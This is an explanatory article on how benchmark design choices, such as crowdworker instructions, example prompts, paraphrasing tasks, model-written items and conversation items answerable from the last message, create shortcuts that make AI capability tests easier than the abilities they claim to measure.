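# How benchmark construction can make a capability test easier than the capability it claims to measure

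## What does it mean for a test to be easier than the ability it names?

A benchmark is a standard test for comparing AI models, made up of a set of items and a rule for scoring responses. Each item pairs an input, such as a question or a piece of faulty code, with a correct answer or a procedure for checking the response. The score is usually the percentage of items a model gets right. GSM8K, a well-known example, consists of grade-school mathematics word problems. A response counts as right if its final answer exactly matches the stored answer, and researchers cite the percentage as a measure of multi-step mathematical reasoning. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) use GSM8K to distinguish what a benchmark contains (a task and a metric) from the phenomenon its makers want to know about.

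The word problems and the matching rule are open to inspection, but a model's reasoning can't be observed directly, so using the problems to measure reasoning means assuming that a model needs it to answer them correctly. That assumption is sometimes wrong, because dataset builders can let in items that a model can answer without the full reasoning. This can happen through their instructions to item writers, the kinds of items they include, the wrong answers they offer or the way they score responses.

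A raw percentage means little unless one knows what a test-taker with no ability would score. On items with four options, the chance level, which is the average score from blind guessing, is 25%. Models sometimes score below chance, and Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks, attributes some of these cases to responses that earn no credit because the answer isn't in the required format. Often a more useful floor is a trivial baseline, the score of a rule too simple to be credited with the ability, such as always giving the most common answer. If "yes" is the right answer to 70% of the items on a yes/no test, chance is 50%, but a program that always prints "yes" scores 70%. A score of 72% on that test is almost no evidence that a model has the ability.

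Much of the early work on this problem used one task, natural language inference. The test-taker reads sentences A and B and decides whether A implies B, contradicts B or leaves B open. If A is "Two children are eating soup in a kitchen", then A implies "Children are eating", contradicts "The kitchen is empty" and leaves open "The soup is hot". These answers are usually called entailment, contradiction and neutral, and if they are equally common, random guessing gets a third right on average. The task looks hard to cheat on because the right answer for "The soup is hot" depends entirely on A.

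### Construct validity

Psychologists have studied the gap between tests and abilities since at least the 1950s, and they call what a test is meant to measure the construct. *Position: Science of AI Evaluation Requires Item-level Benchmark Data* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to AI, where the construct is typically a capability that nobody can observe directly. Construct validity is the degree to which a score is evidence about the construct. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Samuel Messick argued that validity is a property of the meaning people give a score, not of the test itself. The same GSM8K score could therefore be good evidence that a model can do school word problems but weak evidence that it can reason in general.

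*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) contrasts language-model researchers, who often read a benchmark score naively, with psychologists, who have a long list of conditions to check first. One condition is that two independently built tests of the same thing should give strongly correlated scores. This check is probably less informative than it sounds for benchmarks, since two datasets built the same way can share a flaw that makes their scores agree. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026), an audit of a widely used multiple-choice exam for language models, cites Bowman and Dahl's 2021 conclusion that benchmarks presented as measures of general ability rarely have the validity this description implies. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks and found weaknesses in almost all of them.

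In Messick's account, a test can be too narrow and leave out important parts of the construct, or its scores can vary for reasons unrelated to the construct. This variation can push scores either way. A test of subject knowledge that demands a lot of reading gives scores that are too low to poor readers who know the subject, which Messick calls construct-irrelevant difficulty. Construct-irrelevant easiness occurs when "extraneous clues in item or task formats permit some individuals ..." in ways irrelevant to the construct, which makes their scores too high. Messick also counts familiar material as construct-irrelevant easiness, such as a reading passage that some candidates already know or a sight-reading exercise on a piece that some musicians have practised.

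Messick admits that what counts as irrelevant is open to argument. Skill at communicating mathematical ideas seems irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but American mathematics teachers' standards made it part of a broader construct, "mathematical power". Similarly, an AI model that answers a chemistry question by ruling out three absurd options has used some knowledge of chemistry, but whether that is the knowledge the test was meant to measure depends on what its makers said it was for. If they never said, there is no way to settle whether the test is too easy.

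### Shortcuts and the items that allow them

A shortcut is a way to reach the correct answer without using the ability the test is meant to measure. In *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, the benchmark researcher shash42 gives the example of multiple-choice tests whose makers add the wrong options artificially. The correct option can then look different from the others, and a model can sometimes pick it without seeing the question.

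Clues of this kind are often annotation artifacts, which are patterns that people or models leave in test items as they write them and that help predict the answer. Suppose writers of inference items often use "nobody" when they need a sentence that contradicts A. The excess of "nobody" among the contradictions is an artifact. Answering "contradiction" whenever the word appears in B is a shortcut, because it doesn't require reading A. Shortcuts can also exist without artifacts. For example, the last message of an item in a conversational memory test may be a complete question by itself. A model can then answer it without remembering the earlier messages, even though the writer left no pattern that hints at the answer.

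An item is shortcut-solvable if at least one shortcut gives its correct answer, whether or not any model uses that shortcut. By this definition, every item on a four-option test is shortcut-solvable, because one of the rules "always A", "always B", "always C" and "always D" gives the correct answer. That doesn't make all such tests worthless. A claim that some share of a benchmark is shortcut-solvable is therefore meaningful only for a particular shortcut, or a short list of them, and the share has to be compared with what an uninformative rule would get. If "pick the longest option" is right on 45% of four-option items, the relevant figure is the 20 points above the 25% expected by chance.

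### Contamination, wrong labels and saturation

Complaints about benchmarks tend to run shortcuts together with three other troubles, which have different causes and need different remedies.

Contamination is the presence of benchmark items in a model's training data. A clear recent case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from real bug reports in public Python projects. For *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI used one model to question three others (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) and find out what they had memorized of the tasks. All three could reproduce the human programmer's fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for some tasks, and Gemini could do so given only a task's identifier.

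Contamination makes an item easier only for models that were trained on it, so the item may still be a good test of other models. A shortcut is part of the item itself, and any test-taker can use it. Writing new items therefore removes contamination, at least for a while, but doesn't remove shortcuts if the writers use the same method as before.

A wrong label is an error in the answer key, and can reasonably be classed with faulty checking programs and misstated questions. FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems by expert mathematicians. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, an update on 12 June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. Those totals don't separate wrong answer keys from other faults. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records individual cases from January 2026, including a fault in the grader and a misstated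 public problem that several models had answered correctly as written.

Errors like these mostly lower scores below what models have earned, whereas shortcuts raise them, so a benchmark with plenty of both can produce a plausible-looking score. Errors can also increase the advantage a model gets from contamination. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently and found material flaws in 59.4% of them. Some of the flawed tasks had hidden tests that required details the task description never mentioned. A model would have to guess those details unless it had seen the real fix in training.

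Saturation is a separate issue. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the top models' scores can't reliably tell them apart and are close to the highest the benchmark seems to allow. The paper compares the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the statistical noise expected in their scores, and by that standard nearly half of the 60 benchmarks studied are saturated. GPQA Diamond, for example, has 198 graduate-level science questions, on which PhD experts reach 65%, according to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*. On 1 September 2026, the top three models on the *GPQA Diamond* results page of Vals AI, a company that tests models, had scores of 95.45%, 95.20% and 94.70%. One question is worth about half a point, so first and third were about a question and a half apart. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models.

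None of this is evidence of shortcuts. Akhtar and colleagues point out that if a benchmark was valid to begin with, saturation means models can do the task. A benchmark can also have many shortcuts and be far from saturated, if models do well on the items with shortcuts and badly on the rest.

### One score from two accuracies

That last possibility is easy to put into an equation. Suppose a benchmark has N items and someone has established that a share s of them is shortcut-solvable. There are then sN shortcut-solvable items and (1 − s)N others. Write a for a model's accuracy on the shortcut-solvable items and b for its accuracy on the rest. The model gets a × sN + b × (1 − s)N items right, and dividing by N gives the score:

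score = s × a + (1 − s) × b

Because the total score is an average weighted by group size, models with very different abilities can get the same total. In an invented benchmark where 60% of the items can be solved by shortcuts (s = 0.6), a model with 95% on those items and 40% on the rest scores 0.6 × 95 + 0.4 × 40 = 57 + 16 = 73%. A model with 73% on both groups also scores 73%. The first model does much worse when the shortcuts are missing and the second does equally well, but nobody can tell them apart from the total. A third model, with 80% and 60%, scores 72% and ranks below the first, although it is 20 points better on the items that no known shortcut solves. The total can also rise without any improvement on those items, since a gain of 10 points on the shortcut-solvable items raises it by 6.

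The same equation gives the minimum accuracy on the remaining items that a score guarantees. That minimum is (score − s) / (1 − s), which assumes the model gets every shortcut-solvable item right. With s = 0.6, a score of 73% guarantees only 13/40, or 32.5%, on the rest, a little better than guessing on a four-option test, although the model could also have got all of them right. A score of 95% guarantees 87.5%. A very high score is therefore harder to attribute to shortcuts than a middling one, unless shortcut-solvable items make up nearly the whole test. With s = 0.9, a score of 95% guarantees only 50% on the rest.

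Calculating a and b requires knowing which items a model got right, but leaderboards mostly publish totals. Jiang and colleagues argue that we can't tell from the total alone whether a gain reflects reasoning or artifacts, and this is a large part of their case for releasing results item by item.

The split has weaknesses too. The items outside the shortcut-solvable group may simply be harder, in which case a model that uses no shortcuts could also score 95% inside the group and 40% outside it. Some items outside the group may also have shortcuts that nobody has found yet.

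### Could it, and did it?

Evidence about a benchmark has to show whether a test-taker can solve an item without the ability the benchmark names and, separately, whether the model solved it that way.

Whether a test item can be solved without the ability it names depends on the item, so an experimenter can check this without running the model whose score is in dispute. The experimenter hides the part of the input that should be needed to use the ability and sees whether some program can still find the answer. If one can, the item has a shortcut, but a given model may not have used it. For example, if a multiple-choice question asks for the capital of Mongolia and the other three options are fruits, a student could find the answer by elimination, but a student who knows the capital can choose Ulaanbaatar from knowledge.

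Messick thought expert judgement that the items look right was not enough. Testers also need evidence that test-takers use the mental processes the items are meant to require. With human test-takers, they can ask them to think aloud, track their eye movements or time their responses. The equivalent methods for AI models are less settled, and testers can't simply trust a model's own account of how it reached an answer.

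shash42 argues that a shortcut in a benchmark can do harm even if current models don't exploit it. Once developers start training and tuning for the benchmark, they tend to find the easiest way to raise the score, and a comparison between two models may then depend on which one uses the shortcut more. Some benchmark makers consider unexploited shortcuts harmless, a view shash42 often hears and says makes sense only for someone who cares about nothing beyond scores at launch. The argument seems a good reason to fix the items before release, but a much weaker reason to dismiss a score that a model already has, because a model with the ability would do well on those items too.

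## How do instructions to item writers leave clues in the items?

Many benchmarks need more items than researchers have time to write, so researchers pay crowd workers, who do small tasks online, to write them. Workers learn most of what they know about the benchmark from a page of instructions with a short task description and a few examples. Because they are paid per item, they have good reason to find a quick way to satisfy the instructions and keep using it. When workers use the same method thousands of times, it leaves a pattern in the data.

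### One true sentence, one possible, one false

The best-documented case is the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) introduced in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. About 2,500 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk contributed to its 570,152 sentence pairs. Each worker saw the caption of a photo, without the photo, and wrote three new captions: one that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. The original caption became the premise, and each new caption became a hypothesis. Each pair was labelled entailment, neutral or contradiction according to which of the three kinds of caption the worker was trying to write.

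This design had the advantage of producing the three labels in equal numbers. It also let workers write whatever they liked, which gave richer sentences than earlier datasets built by editing existing text.

The easiest way to write a false caption is to follow a formula. One photo's caption was "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock." A worker could look for a subtle falsehood, but adding a "not" is quicker, and SNLI's contradiction for this caption is that the woman is not taking money for any of her sticks. "Nobody" is even easier to use, since it makes a false caption for almost any photo with people in it, and "sleeping" contradicts nearly anything a person in a photo might be doing. The formula for a true caption is to make the original vaguer (here, "at least three people"). For a caption that might be true, workers often invented a motive, in this case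 that the woman is selling sticks to help provide for her family.

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, point out that the instructions gave workers no guidance or incentive to look for less obvious contradictions. A page of frequently asked questions warned workers against reusing one sentence for many captions, but they could still start each new sentence with "Nobody is". In the SNLI sentences that Poliak and colleagues counted, all 52 occurrences of "Nobody" were in contradictions, as were 88% of the 108 occurrences of "sleeping". Contradictions also contained 84% of the occurrences of "cat", probably because so many of the photos showed dogs.

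In 2018 two groups independently measured how much such clues could raise a program's score. Both used a partial-input test, in which they hid part of the input that the task should need, in this case sentence A. A program that sees only B should do no better than one that always gives the most common label.

In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple classifier that uses only the words and pairs of neighbouring words in B. It got 67.0% of the SNLI test right, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most common label. Poliak and colleagues got 69.0% with a neural network. Both groups also tried MultiNLI, a successor to SNLI that kept the three requests but took its premises from fiction, letters, telephone calls and other sources. The simple classifier scored 53.9% on MultiNLI, where guessing the most common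 label scores 35.4%.

Gururangan and colleagues say that two thirds of SNLI can be solved from artifacts, which slightly overstates their result because some of the right answers must have been luck. If we assume that the classifier either recognises a clue or guesses, 67% accuracy means it recognised clues in about half of the items. The same calculation gives a little under 30% for MultiNLI. These shares are still very large for a test that is supposed to be about the relation between two sentences.

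They also compared how three of the best models of the time did on the items their classifier had got right and the items it had got wrong. The strongest model scored 86.5% on the whole SNLI test, 93.4% on the items the classifier got right from B alone, and 72.7% on the rest. The overall score is roughly the average of the other two, weighted by each group's share of the items (0.67 × 93.4 + 0.33 × 72.7 ≈ 86.6). The published score was about 14 points higher than the model's accuracy on items without a known clue. Those items may also be harder, which would explain some of the gap. The model's 72.7% is still far above chance, so it was doing much more than spotting clues such as "nobody".

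The recipes also appear outside photo captions. MedNLI is a clinical inference dataset whose writers also had to supply one entailed, one neutral and one contradictory sentence for each premise. Its makers reported a score of 61.9 for a classifier that saw only B, the sentence the writer supplied, but they didn't look into the cause. *MedNLI Is Not Immune* (2021) repeats the test with a simple classifier and again finds a score well above the baseline. The classifier did best on contradictions, identifying about 73% of them, compared with 54% of the entailments.

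Poliak and colleagues ran their test on ten inference datasets and found larger gains on the two that asked people to write B for a given label, SNLI and MultiNLI, than on most of the others. The classifier beat always guessing the most common label by about 35 points on SNLI and 20 on MultiNLI. In five other datasets, B came from a rule, a program or existing text, and people only judged the pair. The classifier gained nothing on three of those five and 5 to 7 points on the other two. The last three datasets were converted automatically from older ones, and the classifier gained 21 points on one of them. Its items include sentences such as "Experts were sentient", which anyone can judge without reading A.

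Poliak and colleagues were cautious and saw no general trend by method of construction. I'd put it slightly differently.

Ten datasets are too few to establish a rule, and in one of those with no gain, always guessing the most common label was already right 85% of the time, which left little room for improvement. But the gains were largest where people wrote sentences on request, and the words that give away the label in SNLI are the ones one would expect from its instructions.

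### Examples that writers imitate

The SNLI instructions used the caption "Two dogs are running through a field" as an example, with "There are animals outdoors" as a true caption, "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" as a possible one and "The pets are sitting on a couch" as a false one. Gururangan and colleagues found that "outdoors" and "animal" were among the words most typical of entailments in the dataset, and that purpose clauses like "to catch a stick" were typical of neutral sentences. They suspected that the example had primed the workers. The evidence is circumstantial, since vaguer words are a natural choice for a true caption anyway.

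Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, looked for the same effect in 14 language benchmarks, most of them question-answering tests. They read the examples in each benchmark's instructions and noted recurring patterns of two or more words. They merged patterns that were similar in meaning or wording, and called the most frequent one the dominant pattern. They then used a program to search the collected items for it. On average, the dominant pattern appeared in 72.7% of the instruction examples and 60.5% of the collected items.

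The clearest case is in MC-TACO, a test of common sense about time. In the part about how long events last, all three examples in the instructions began with "how long", and so did 87.6% of the test items. Item writers sometimes used a pattern even more often than the examples did. In Quoref, a test of working out whom or what a phrase refers to, questions like "What is the name" made up 36% of the examples and about 60% of the test items.

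Some of the other patterns are much weaker evidence. For several benchmarks the dominant pattern is "what" followed by an auxiliary verb such as "is" or "did", and plenty of English questions start that way even when the writer hasn't seen an example. To test whether the examples were responsible, Parmar and colleagues asked ten graduate students in language processing to write questions for MC-TACO and Quoref, with and without examples in the instructions. Without examples, the share of MC-TACO questions containing "How long" fell from 68% to 38%, and the share of Quoref questions containing "What is the name" fell from 32% to 8%. The experiment was tiny and the students weren't crowd workers, but the differences are large and this is the only part of the study that varies the examples directly.

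Unlike "nobody" in SNLI, a repeated opening such as "How long" doesn't reveal the answer, but it makes the test narrower than its name implies and makes the test items resemble the training items. A model can therefore do well by learning one type of question. Parmar and colleagues tested for this on seven of the benchmarks. They trained models on either the pattern items alone or the full training set, then scored each model separately on test items with and without the pattern. The table gives the average results for two sizes of T5, a language model from 2019. The scores are F1, which gives partial credit for answers that overlap with the stored one.

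| Training items | Model size | Test items with the pattern | Test items without it | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern items only | Base | 55.9 | 42.2 | 24.5% |
| Pattern items only | Large | 54.5 | 50.0 | 8.3% |
| Full training set | Base | 56.4 | 52.4 | 7.1% |
| Full training set | Large | 54.8 | 53.4 | 2.6% |

People normally use these benchmarks with the full training set, so the usual overstatement is the roughly 7% and 3% in the bottom rows, or 4 points and 1.4 points. With full training, the large model did better on items without the pattern on three of the six benchmarks it was tested on, although the biggest reversal was on ROPES, whose test has just 42 pattern items. BART, another model of that period, had gaps of about 10% at both sizes, so we can't safely conclude that larger models are immune.

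Much of the 24.5% average gap for base models comes from DROP, a test of reasoning with numbers. Without DROP, the gap is about 16%. The researchers used a different model for DROP, and the averages for large models don't include it. When trained only on pattern items, the DROP model scored 75.7 on pattern items and 31.8 on the rest. With full training, it scored 78.9 on the items without the pattern, so those items weren't inherently harder, and the 31.8 came from the model never having seen questions like them.

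### Asking for the same thing in other words

Benchmark builders often ask workers to paraphrase a sentence to collect different ways of saying the same thing. The original sentence then becomes part of the instructions, and workers tend to reuse its wording.

Jiang, Kummerfeld and Lasecki (2017), in *Understanding Task Design Trade-offs in Crowdsourced Paraphrase Collection*, tested 13 versions of a paraphrasing task. In each version they collected ten paraphrases of each of 20 sentences, for 2,600 in total. In the standard version, workers had to write two new sentences with the same meaning and saw two examples in which both the words and the sentence structure changed. Other versions changed the examples, the bonus, the workflow or the source of the sentences. The researchers judged by hand whether each paraphrase kept the meaning, and scored how far its wording departed from the original,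 from 0 for a copy to 100 for no shared words or phrases.

When the examples showed only changes of vocabulary, the score for new wording fell from 68 to 55, because workers made the sort of change they had just seen. But the share of paraphrases that kept the meaning rose from 74% to 90%. A bonus for writing something no other worker had written made no clear difference to the score, which was 69 with the bonus and 66 without it. Showing people what an original answer looks like may therefore do more than telling them to be original or paying them for it.

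The prompt sentence also affected the paraphrases. In one version, later workers often reworded an earlier worker's paraphrase instead of the original sentence, and the score for new wording rose to 74. Correctness fell to 68%, but that drop could have been due to chance. With longer sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*, the score for new wording was only 38, because workers often moved large pieces around without changing them.

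If a benchmark's items are paraphrases that share most of their words with the original sentences, a program can match them by counting shared words, so the test is weak evidence that it recognises the same meaning in different language. An instruction to keep certain words makes this worse. Suppose workers turn the template "reserve a table at [restaurant] for [time]" into natural speech but must copy the name and the time exactly, so that a program can label them afterwards. The model under test can then also find "7:30 pm" by matching characters, and it never has to interpret "half past seven".

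Uniform wording can also come from the benchmark's builders. Schema-Guided Dialogue (SGD) tests whether a model can keep track of what a user wants from services such as hotel booking. The model reads the conversation along with a schema, a set of short descriptions of the service and the information it needs. In SGD-X, a version of the test, people reworded the descriptions in five ways, each further from the original, and left the conversations unchanged. A model that understands the descriptions should do about equally well on both versions.

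In *More Robust Schema-Guided Dialogue State Tracking via Tree-Based Paraphrase Ranking*, Coca, Tseng and colleagues (2023) trained two models on the original descriptions. When the descriptions were reworded, one model's accuracy fell from 69.8% to 56.5% and the other's from 70.0% to 50.4%. The researchers attribute the good scores on the original test partly to the uniform style of its descriptions, a point they credit to the makers of SGD-X.

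The size of the drop is less certain than its existence. Coca and colleagues couldn't reproduce the fall from 72.6% to 64.0% that the SGD-X paper had reported for the second model. The rewordings also don't always mean exactly the same as the originals, so a model may sometimes lose information it needs. Still, the first model reached 69.7% on the human rewordings when Coca and colleagues included them in training. That is a best case, because the model had already seen the descriptions it was tested on, but it suggests that the rewordings kept most of the necessary information.

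### Do better instructions help?

If asking workers to write three sentences leaves clues in the items, one remedy is to stop asking them to write. Vania, Chen and Bowman (2020) tried this in *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples*. One of their methods automatically paired similar sentences from news or Wikipedia. Another took matching sentences in two languages and translated the foreign one into English. Workers only had to choose a label for each pair, and the researchers got about twice as many pairs for the same money as when workers wrote the sentences.

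The link between negation and contradiction weakened, as they had hoped, but word overlap became a stronger clue. In the automatically paired news sentences, A and B shared on average 47% of their distinct words when the label was entailment and 22% when it was contradiction. For written sentences, the figures were 24% and 18%. A program could therefore do fairly well by answering "entailment" whenever the sentences shared many words. A test that hides A would not detect this clue, because counting shared words requires both sentences.

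Training on the new data also lowered the language model RoBERTa's scores on five other language tasks by about 4 to 5 points on average, while training on worker-written data left them nearly unchanged. With the older model BERT, the methods hardly differed. Vania and colleagues concluded that having workers write the sentences was still the best known option, which their subtitle calls the "best of bad options".

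In *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection*, Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues (2020) had a team of 19 professional annotators produce 8,500 training items under each of five sets of instructions. The standard set asked for three new sentences, as for MultiNLI. One variant replaced the premise with a whole paragraph. Two others filled the answer boxes with text to edit, either a copy of the premise or a similar sentence from elsewhere. In the last, annotators had to write one sentence that was true of one premise but not of a second, similar one, and another that was false only of the first. The table shows how well RoBERTa could guess the labels from B alone, and how well it did on SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language tasks, after training on each dataset.

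| What annotators did | Accuracy from B alone | SuperGLUE average |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote new sentences | 57.9% | 72.2 |
| Wrote about a paragraph | 48.3% | 70.3 |
| Edited a copy of the premise | 40.4% | 69.6 |
| Edited a similar sentence | 45.1% | 70.3 |
| Wrote against a second premise | 56.9% (two labels only) | 69.2 |

Editing the premise removed most of the clues. In the standard data, 231 of the 255 appearances of "never" were in contradictions, whereas no negation word was among the four strongest clues in the edited data. With both sentences visible, accuracy fell only from 84.8% to 82.9%, so noisier labels can't explain why accuracy from B alone fell by more than 17 points. Shared words didn't become a clear clue, presumably because all three edited sentences started from the same text.

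The paper's title calls these results negative because every variant was less useful than the standard instructions as preparation for SuperGLUE, which matters to someone who wants training data. The middle column matters more to someone building a test, and there the editing instructions look like a success. The researchers suggest that their variants may help with evaluation data, but they built no test sets, so the study doesn't show how good a benchmark the edited items would make.

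A year later Nangia, Sugawara and colleagues (2021), in *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol*, ran a randomised trial in which crowd workers wrote multiple-choice questions about short passages. They told all writers to avoid repeating the passage's words in the answer options, and to write wrong options that would fool someone who hadn't read carefully. One group got only these instructions. A second group also had to explain the reasoning each question required. The other two groups went through a tutorial and three practice rounds, with feedback and elimination after each round. Experts graded one of these groups, and other crowd workers graded the other. Each of the four groups produced about 1,500 questions.

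Expert grading worked best. On questions where all the human checkers agreed, people beat RoBERTa by 13.9 points, compared with 7.0 for the group with basic instructions. A model shown the answer options without the question also did worst on the expert-graded set, so the questions seem to have been harder partly because the options contained fewer clues. Written explanations didn't help. The gap in that group was 5.5 points, and many of the explanations were duplicates or so trivial that they would have fit any question.

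The advantage is less consistent with a stronger model. When all checkers agreed on the answer, UnifiedQA trailed people by 6.7 points on the expert-graded questions and 2.9 on the basic ones, but without that restriction the gaps were 3.0 and 3.3. The trial also doesn't show how much of the effect came from teaching writers and how much from dropping the weaker ones, since only a fifth of those who finished the tutorial reached the final round. Expert grading cost $3.76 a question, not counting the experts' time, compared with $1.75 for the basic method, while grading by crowd workers cost $5 and achieved less than expert grading.

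### When models write the items

Developers increasingly have language models write test items, which is cheaper than paying people. Models don't get bored or hurry to the next payment, which is a reason to hope they would avoid the workers' recipes. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B the instructions that SNLI's workers had received, with a small change to the output format, and collected about 140,000 sentence pairs from each.

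The models left stronger clues than the people had. A classifier given only B got between 86% and 96% right on the model-written datasets, against 72% on SNLI. A simpler program that used only the ten most informative words scored above 60% on every model-written dataset, but on SNLI it barely beat always guessing the most common label. GPT-4 used "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times in its training sentences, and Mistral did the same with "sitting on a bench". Both phrases can contradict many different sentences, much like the workers' "sleeping".

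Words from the prompt's worked example also became clues. The example included the sentence "There are animals outdoors", and "There" was a strong sign of entailment in the sentences written by GPT-4 and Mistral, though not in those written by people. In Mistral's sentences, 99% of the word's 16,707 appearances were in entailments. Two of Llama's clues for neutral sentences, "Someone" and "catch", came from the same example.

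Lack of variety is a more plausible explanation than copying from SNLI. SNLI had some 2,500 writers with different habits, while each of these datasets came from a single model answering the same prompt tens of thousands of times. The models could have memorized SNLI, which was public long before their training, but copying is unlikely because Proebsting and Poliak found little shared wording between the new sentences and the human ones for the same captions, and a manual review of thousands of examples showed that the content differed too.

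All three models date from 2023, and the researchers deliberately left their output unfiltered. Newer models may write more varied sentences, particularly if a developer changes the prompt or removes repetitive items. But checking for wrong labels wouldn't be enough. Proebsting and Poliak checked 300 pairs from each dataset by hand and agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels and 92.7% of SNLI's, even though GPT-4's sentences were much easier to label without reading the premise.

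## When is the latest message enough to answer a conversation item?

Hiding sentence A exposed the clues in inference items, and hiding the earlier messages works as a similar check on conversation items. Each item in a conversation benchmark is a series of messages between a user and an assistant, and the model has to reply to the last one. These benchmarks are usually meant to measure some form of using the conversation's history, but some last messages, such as "Which fruits are typically red?", can be answered without it.

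### Hiding the earlier messages

In a last-turn-only test, an experimenter runs a model on the full conversations, then again with only the latest message from each. Anything else the item supplies, such as a document to answer from, stays in both runs. The experimenter compares the two scores, and people label the items that nobody could answer properly without an earlier message.

The labels matter because a high average can hide a complete failure to use the history. Suppose 20 of a benchmark's 100 items require the history. A model that doesn't use the earlier messages could get all 20 of these wrong and still score 72% by getting 90% of the other 80 right. A second model that gets 90% right in both groups scores 90%. If the history is removed, the first model's score stays the same, while the second model's score falls by up to 18 points.

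But if only 5 of the 100 items needed the history, even the second model would lose at most 4.5 points. A small drop can therefore mean that the model ignores the history or that few items need it, and the scores alone don't show which.

A large drop in score without the history is ambiguous too. A model trained on long conversations may do badly on a bare message because it was never trained on one, so careful experimenters also train a version on the shortened input. The history can also contain a shortcut, as it does in QuAC, a dataset of about 14,000 conversations in which a "student" asks about a section of a Wikipedia article that only the "teacher" can see, and the teacher answers with excerpts.

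Choi, He and colleagues (2018), in *QuAC*, labelled 100 of the questions by hand and classed 86% of them as contextual. That figure includes questions that refer only to the article's subject, which don't need the conversation. For example, "When did he start painting?" counts as contextual, although the model also receives the article's title, which shows that "he" is Paul Cézanne. Only about 40% of the questions refer to something earlier in the conversation. Another 11% ask whether there is anything else of interest, and the answer also depends on what the teacher has already said.

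Their baseline model scored 50.2 F1 without earlier turns and 60.1 with two. In *A Simple but Effective Method to Incorporate Multi-turn Context with BERT*, Ohsugi, Saito and colleagues (2019) got a similar rise with a stronger model, from 55.0 to 65.4. Going back further than two turns didn't help.

Some of this gain probably has little to do with following the conversation. The answer to a QuAC question is usually close to the previous answer in the article. Choi and colleagues tried a rule that guesses from the previous answer's position without using the question. It scored 31.5, compared with 22.5 for always replying that there is no answer. The models also received the correct earlier answers, which an assistant in a real conversation may not have. When Ohsugi and colleagues substituted their model's own predictions, its score fell from 65.4 to 56.7, barely better than with no history.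 On CoQA, a similar dataset in which the person asking can see the text, the same substitution lowered the score by only 2.4 points.

### How many later questions stand alone?

*MTRAG* (Katsis, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from IBM Research, labels whether questions are standalone, which is the kind of label a last-turn-only test needs. It consists of 110 conversations in which an assistant has to search a document collection before answering. The people who wrote the conversations deliberately varied their questions and sometimes referred back to earlier turns. Even so, *MTRAG* classes 555 of the 675 search tasks after the first turn as standalone, so a search system that ignored the history would have a complete question in 82% of these tasks.

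Katsis and colleagues compared searching with the latest message as written and searching with a version that a language model had rewritten to include whatever it needed from the conversation. For example, the model turned "its address?" into a question about Apple's address. With the best of three search systems, the top five results contained 49% of the relevant passages for the original messages and 52% for the rewritten ones.

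Rewriting produced an average gain of only 3 points, but most of the questions could not have gained much, so the gain on the rest could be much larger. If rewriting helped only the 120 questions that don't stand alone, it raised the share of passages found for them by roughly 19 points, from about 23% to 42%. The real figure is probably lower, since rewriting may have helped some of the other questions too.

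Searching with the whole conversation, the simplest way to use the history, did worse than searching with only the latest message, often because it returned the same passages repeatedly. The later questions were also hard for reasons unrelated to missing context. Even with rewriting, the system found only 48% of the passages for later questions that stand alone, compared with 89% for opening questions.

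A conversation item can require more than the latest message but still need very little memory. *DB3 Team's Solution For Meta KDD Cup' 25* (2025) reports that the team's question-answering system did almost as well with one previous exchange as with the whole conversation. The team kept that exchange because many questions didn't name the thing they were about.

### FaithDial

FaithDial is the best-documented case of a conversation benchmark that gave little reward for using the conversation. Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues (2022) built it to reduce hallucination, meaning statements that the supplied information doesn't support. They started from Wizard of Wikipedia, an older dataset in which one person asks about a topic and another replies using a fact from Wikipedia. The people replying often made things up or described their own experiences, and only 20.9% of their replies kept to the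 fact. Crowd workers edited 84.7% of the replies to correct this, and 94.4% of the 500 replies checked afterwards were faithful.

FaithDial's guidelines told workers to use only the supplied fact and to paraphrase it. Copying was prohibited, and the researchers ran automatic checks for it. If the fact didn't answer the user's question, the worker had to admit ignorance and then present the fact in an engaging way. The reply also had to be relevant to "the previous utterance". When a reply was faithful but unhelpful, the paper asks for coherence with the whole conversation, but the form that workers filled in mentions only the previous utterance. A worker could therefore meet every requirement by reading one message and one fact.

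The main scoring tool, a hallucination detector trained by Dziri and colleagues, had even less context, since it receives the fact and the reply but none of the conversation. It flagged 1.4% of the replies from their best model. Human graders found hallucinations in 19.9% of a sample of 200, so the detector was already undercounting them. A later model, FLAN-base, reduced the flagged share to 0.3%.

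In *CHARP*, Ghaddar, Alfonso-Hermelo and colleagues (2024) then tested how much of the conversation a model needed to get scores like these. They trained copies of GODEL-base, a dialogue model, on different amounts of history and also varied how much history the copies received at test time. All the models also received the fact. BLEU in the table measures how many short runs of words a reply shares with the stored one.

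| History in training | History at test | BLEU | Flagged as hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | All | 15.5 | 0.3% |
| Last turn only | All | 15.0 | 0.6% |
| All | Last turn only | 14.3 | 0.3% |
| Last turn only | Last turn only | 14.3 | 0.2% |
| All | None | 13.1 | 0.0% |

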